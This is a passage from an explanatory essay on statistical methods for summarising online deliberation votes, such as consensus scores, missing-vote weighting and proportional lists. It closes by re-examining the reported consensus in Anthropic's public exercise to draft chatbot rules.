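A separate test, shuffling the votes, checks whether the groups are real. For each statement, the convener randomly reassigns the agrees, disagrees and passes among the people who cast them. This preserves each statement's popularity and the pattern of missing votes, but any resemblance between two people's votes is now due to chance. The convener then forms groups from the shuffled votes and repeats both steps a few hundred times.

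The figure to compare is the typical gap between the groups, because the consensus scores of popular statements barely change. With two groups of equal size, a statement with overall agreement *p* scores

$$p^2 - \left(\frac{\text{gap}}{2}\right)^2$$

With 80% overall agreement and no gap between the groups, the score is 0.64. If the real groups agree at 90% and 70%, it is 0.63. The difference is much clearer on contested statements. With 50% overall agreement, the score is 0.25 without a gap but only 0.09 if the groups agree at 90% and 10%. So the evidence that an agreed statement has support across a divide comes mostly from other statements, on which the groups disagree. If the typical gap is 11 points in the real votes and 10 in the shuffled ones, the convener should drop the groups and report overall agreement.

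### Allowing for missing votes

Every agreement rate should have a separate interval for each group. In the earlier insurance example, 47 of 58 voters in one group agreed and 29 of 38 in the other. A standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) runs from 69% to 89% for the larger group and from 61% to 87% for the smaller. The convener can then write that at least about 60% of each group probably supports compulsory insurance. Ranking statements by the lower end of the interval in the least supportive group would also keep a statement from reaching the top because six voters happened to agree with it.

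These intervals assume that the people who voted on a statement resemble those who didn't. Without that assumption, the votes only loosely constrain overall agreement. Suppose 15.5% of participants voted on a statement and 80% of those voters agreed. Overall agreement could be anywhere from 12%, if everyone else disagreed, to 97%, if everyone else agreed.

One reason the assumption can fail is that people who vote on many statements are more likely to have voted on any given one. Suppose half of 100 participants vote on 10% of the statements and the other half vote on 90%. A typical statement gets five votes from the light voters and 45 from the heavy voters. If 60% of light voters and 90% of heavy voters agree with it, the raw agreement rate is 87%, but the rate among all 100 people is 75%.

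Weighting can correct this. If $\pi_i$ is the chance that participant *i* would see the statement and vote on it, each vote gets the weight $1/\pi_i$:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\sum_{i \text{ agreed}} 1/\pi_i}{\sum_{i \text{ voted}} 1/\pi_i}$$

Each light voter now counts for ten people and each heavy voter for 1.11. The two halves have equal weight again, and the estimate averages 75%. But half of the estimate depends on five people's votes, so the margin of error is about 22 points. A convener might reasonably cap the weights and accept some bias in exchange for a steadier estimate.

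Weighting can't recover the views of people who had no chance of seeing a statement. Most participants visit once, so most of those who came on the first day couldn't have voted on a statement added on the fifth. For late statements, the report can only describe the views of people who visited after the statement was added.

These chances are also uncertain, because Polis exports leave out how the opinion map changed, which statements a participant saw without voting and, usually, when moderators acted. A researcher can use vote times to reconstruct much of the routing formula, then repeat the weighting under a few plausible versions of the rest and report the range. If a statement's agreement stays between 78% and 83% under all of them, routing hardly affects it.

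### Scores that don't depend on one grouping

Blair and colleagues designed pairwise disagreement and the *p*-mean to avoid relying on a single set of groups. To score a statement *x*, take any other statement *y* in the pool and divide the voters into those who approved of *y* and those who didn't. Let *w* be the share of voters who approved of *y*. Let $a_1$ be the share of *y*'s approvers who approved of *x*, and $a_2$ the share of everyone else who did. The two scores for this division are

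$$\text{pairwise disagreement} = 4w(1-w)\,a_1 a_2$$

$$p\text{-mean} = \left(w\,a_1^{\,p} + (1-w)\,a_2^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The statement's final score is the average over all the divisions the pool provides. In the first formula, the factor 4*w*(1 − *w*) is 1 when *y* splits the voters evenly and 0.36 when it splits them 90 to 10, so lopsided divisions count for less. In the second, lowering *p* from 1 gives more weight to the less supportive side. As *p* approaches minus infinity, the score for each division approaches the lower of the two rates, which is max-min agreement.

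The reason for averaging over divisions is that only averages of this kind satisfy three axioms, as Blair and colleagues prove. First, a score should treat all voters alike. Second, it should stay the same if every voter is copied the same number of times. Third, if two pools of statements are combined, the score in the combined pool should be the average of the scores in the two pools, weighted by their sizes.

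Each of the two formulas follows from further axioms. Pairwise disagreement follows if the score ignores how the people who *don't* approve are spread across the two sides and rewards an equal number of approvers on each side. The *p*-mean follows if the score instead rewards equal approval rates and halves when both rates halve. So the axioms don't settle the earlier question of whether to reward equal numbers or equal rates.

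Suppose a town has 100 residents. Half rent and half own their homes, half cycle and half drive, and there are 25 people in each of the four combinations. All the renters and none of the owners approve of a rent cap. All the cyclists and none of the drivers approve of a car-free centre. Two more proposals each have 60% approval overall:

| | More cycle parking | Publish the city budget |
|---|---|---|
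| Renters, owners | 60%, 60% | 60%, 60% |
| Cyclists, drivers | 100%, 20% | 60%, 60% |
| Pairwise disagreement | (0.36 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.28 | (0.36 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.36 |
| *p*-mean, lower rate | (0.60 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.40 | (0.60 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.60 |

The averages exclude the divisions made by the two proposals themselves, which would affect both scores equally. If Polis grouped these people by housing alone, both proposals would score 0.36, and the scores wouldn't show that drivers dislike one of them. The new scores reflect this second disagreement. They also don't shrink as the number of groups grows, and they can't jump when the software regroups people.

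Pairwise disagreement still strongly favors popular statements. Blair and colleagues show that it ranks statements by the square of the approval rate, multiplied by how often two approvers disagree on other statements. Two people picked from a large crowd disagree on at most half of the statements on average. So if a statement has 90% approval and its approvers disagree on 30% of statements, no statement with less than about 70% approval can rank above it. This helps explain why pairwise disagreement chose the most popular of the three winners in the Seattle conversation. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that neither score distinguishes two hostile camps from a crowd with many scattered views.

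The axiom about combining pools guarantees that a skewed pool distorts both scores. The pairwise disagreement score for cycle parking can change without anyone changing their mind about cycle parking. It drops from 0.28 to 0.21 if somebody adds nine statements that divide cyclists from drivers exactly as the car-free centre does, and rises to 0.35 if the nine statements divide renters from owners instead.

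The new scores don't remove the need to check who voted, either. Blair and colleagues' estimates for incomplete votes assume that the chance of a vote depends on the statement and not on the voter. That assumption fails in the example of light and heavy voters, so the new scores would need the same weighting as a plain agreement rate.

Some conveners will want to keep groups, because a report about "group A" and "group B" is easier to explain. They could at least form the groups by several methods and mark the statements that keep high support under every method. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) points out that principal components analysis wasn't designed for agree/disagree data, and that k-means can leave some people in a group whose centre is far from their own views. It suggests "fair clustering" methods, which try to represent everyone's views reasonably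 well.

### Topics and platitudes

Easy subjects can still crowd out hard ones under any of these scores. Milli and colleagues suggest taking topics into account, which a civic report can do by listing the top two or three statements on each topic. In Bowling Green, the best-supported idea on rent regulation would then appear even if forty ideas for attractions were more popular. The report should show each group's agreement rate beside the statement, because the best-supported idea on a hard topic may have only 55% support in one group.

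Whoever draws the topic boundaries has some power over the list. Splitting "attractions" into museums, sports and restaurants, for example, would triple its space. Using the categories of an existing plan, as Warren County's planners did, limits this power, particularly if the convener chooses the categories before seeing the votes.

Platitudes are harder to deal with. Blair and colleagues suggest that moderators or a language model could rate how substantial each statement is, and that platitudes and off-topic statements should count for less. However, the lower weight applies when the divisions a platitude creates are used to score other statements. The few people who reject "Housing policy should be fair" would no longer count as an important side in the *p*-mean, but that statement could still top the list.

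To keep platitudes out of the top ten, a convener would need a separate step, such as printing general principles and specific proposals in two lists. This seems better than lowering the scores of principles, because a shared principle is still a finding and readers can see how general it is. The ratings used to sort the statements should be public, since a statement that some people consider a platitude can be the main demand of others.

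### Choosing statements that represent people

A summary can also aim to cover the range of opinion instead of finding the most agreement. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern and colleagues, 2022) starts from the list of most-supported comments that Polis displays, which amounts to ordinary approval voting. If 51% of participants approve of one set of comments and 49% approve of another, every place on the list goes to a comment from the first set. The lists of statements that distinguish each group reduce the problem, but Halpern and colleagues note that these lists don't guarantee representation in any rigorous sense.

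Proportional approval voting is one rule that does better. A participant's first approved statement on the list adds 1 point to the list's total, their second adds 1/2, their third 1/3, and so on. The aim is to pick the list with the highest total. Suppose 70 people approve of one set of statements, 30 approve of another, and the list is built one statement at a time. The first place goes to the larger side (70 points against 30), and so does the second (35 against 30). A third statement for the larger side would add only 23.3 points, so the smaller side gets the next place. A list of ten built this way has seven statements from the larger side and three from the smaller.

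*Improving Bowling Green / Warren County*, an interactive web page, lets readers apply this and about ten other rules to 896 comments from a local Polis poll. It compares the resulting lists by popularity (the total number of approvals) and inclusion (the percentage of participants who approved of at least one comment on the list). A convener could print both figures under any list. If a consensus list has 70% inclusion, 30% of participants haven't approved of anything on it, though some may never have seen those comments.

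Missing votes make proportional rules unreliable for the same reason. If the software treats an unseen statement as one the participant didn't approve of, statements with few votes will look unpopular and may not be selected. Halpern and colleagues therefore designed a method that uses earlier votes to decide which statements to show next, and proved that it can represent people fairly even if each person votes on a small fraction of the statements. This guarantee doesn't apply when a proportional rule is used on votes that Polis has already collected.

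Another approach is to write new statements. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to turn survey answers about abortion policy into five statements, then asked a new sample of 100 Americans how well each one captured their opinion. It matched 20 people to each statement, so that one bland statement couldn't stand for everybody, and chose the matching with the highest average rating. Of the 100 people, 84 felt their statement represented them "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

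A baseline list did nearly as well, with 78 people in the top two categories and three below "well". The difference of six people is too small to prove much about the method. The more useful result is that five statements could represent almost everyone on abortion, where a consensus list would probably contain little of substance. Because this result comes from a fresh sample, it also avoids the winner's curse.

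*The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024) compared such methods in a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample. Participants judged how well a summary represented their concerns. The summaries came from Polis's own method, a social-choice rule meant to portray all perspectives, and a method based on argumentation theory that avoids putting opposing comments into the same perspective. Participants consistently felt better represented by the social-choice summary than by the Polis one, though Venkat adds that the social-choice rule needs more theoretical work before it suits real conversations.

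Venkat's trial used random assignment, so it is better evidence than the satisfaction surveys that organisers usually offer. But it addresses a narrower question than a policymaker might ask, because people can feel well represented by a list that gives the wrong impression of how many others share each view. The trial is still a good reason for officials who have to describe public opinion to print a proportional list beside the consensus list, with the share of participants who support each statement.

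### A corrected report on the chatbot rules

Huang and colleagues published enough about Anthropic's public exercise to correct part of its report without the raw votes. Anthropic's *CCAI public comparison 2023* (2023) describes "a high degree of consensus on most statements", but the published median supports a more exact claim. Half of the 275 statements had a consensus score of about 0.70 or more. Since neither group's rate can be above 100%, a score of 0.70 means that agreement was at least 70% in each group, so both groups clearly supported at least half of the statements.

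The researchers merged similar statements, so the number that passed the cut-off has to be estimated. They combined about 70 original statements into 33 of the 75 principles. If each of the other 42 principles came from a single statement, about 110 of the 275 statements passed, or 40%.

Luck affected which statements near the cut-off were chosen, but it probably had little effect on the overall level of support for the chosen statements. If the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.2, which is a guess from their range, and chance moves each score by about 0.05, then luck would raise the average score of the top 40% by only about 0.01.

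Some of the basic counts need checking too. Both accounts give an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people is 38 each. The figure of 34 may have come from dividing by the 1,127 submitted statements instead. The two opinion groups in Huang and colleagues' chart have 708 and 386 members, a total of 1,094, which is more than the 1,002 participants. The chart probably includes people the researchers later removed as invalid, as Huang and colleagues say of a similar chart in their earlier account. Neither discrepancy changes the main result, but anyone repeating the analysis should form the groups again after cleaning the data.

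| Part of the report | What the published figures show | What needs the votes or texts |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 1,127 submitted, 275 admitted, about 110 above the cut-off, 75 principles | How many of the 850 or so rejected statements raised real disputes |
| Spread of agreement | Scores from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70 | Agreement in each group for every statement |
| Unpopular statements | Four examples, including "AI should have emotion" | Whether both groups disagreed or many people passed |
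| Divided statements | Two examples, on the common good and individual liberty | The full list, ordered by the gap between groups |
| Missing votes | People cast at most 14% of the possible votes | Intervals for each group and the effect of routing |
| Luck | Small effect on the average, larger near the cut-off | Agreement in a half that did not select the statements |
| Groups | Two groups | Whether they differ more than groups in shuffled votes |

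The researchers released their data, so someone could fill in most of the last column. Until then, a fair summary might read:

> About 1,000 American adults who had recently read about and discussed generative AI proposed rules for a chatbot. Moderators admitted 275 of 1,127 proposals. At least half of these had the support of about 70% or more of the voters in each of two opinion groups. The researchers used the 110 or so highest-scoring statements, a number they chose to match the length of an existing constitution. Some statements that just missed the list had almost as much support. Few people agreed that an AI should have emotion or should never give advice. Rules that put the common good or individual liberty first did not win enough support in both groups. Participants did not vote on what the chatbot should do when two rules conflict.

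This wording is longer than "a high degree of consensus" and still reports a lot of agreement. A developer can also see from it where the public gave no instructions.

### What a developer can do with divided statements

A developer should first check whether a statement that missed the cut-off divides people. A statement with 80% support in each group scores 0.64 and would have failed Anthropic's test, although hardly anyone would call it divisive. Other statements may have failed because many people chose "pass" instead of agreeing or disagreeing. These need clearer wording or an example, and the developer can then put them to another vote.

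When people really do want different things, the developer doesn't always have to choose between them. If the chatbot has a setting for it, a grieving user who wants religious comfort and one who wants secular advice can each get what they prefer. This works when the answer mainly affects the person asking, so it doesn't work for a request to write persuasive misinformation. The people the misinformation would harm aren't in the conversation and can't change the setting.

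For such cases the developer needs a single rule, and people who disagree about an issue may still agree on how a chatbot should handle it. People on opposite sides of the abortion debate might both accept an assistant that explains each side's best arguments. A developer can test this by asking each group to vote on the rule. Even a popular rule needs limits, because giving both sides equal time would mislead users when the evidence strongly favours one.

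Huang and colleagues also considered keeping every statement and giving the popular ones more weight in training. This would work well for a statement that narrowly missed the cut-off, but badly for opposing statements. Suppose the rule favouring the common good scored 0.40 and the rule favouring individual liberty scored 0.30. When the two rules called for different answers, the grader would pick the common good about 57% of the time. The chatbot would learn a slight preference for the common good, which neither side had asked for.

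People will still be divided on some statements after these steps, and the company will have to decide what to do about them. It could ask a panel with time for discussion to decide, starting from a proportional list of statements. If the company decides alone, it can label any resulting rule in its published constitution as its own choice and print the public's vote beside it.
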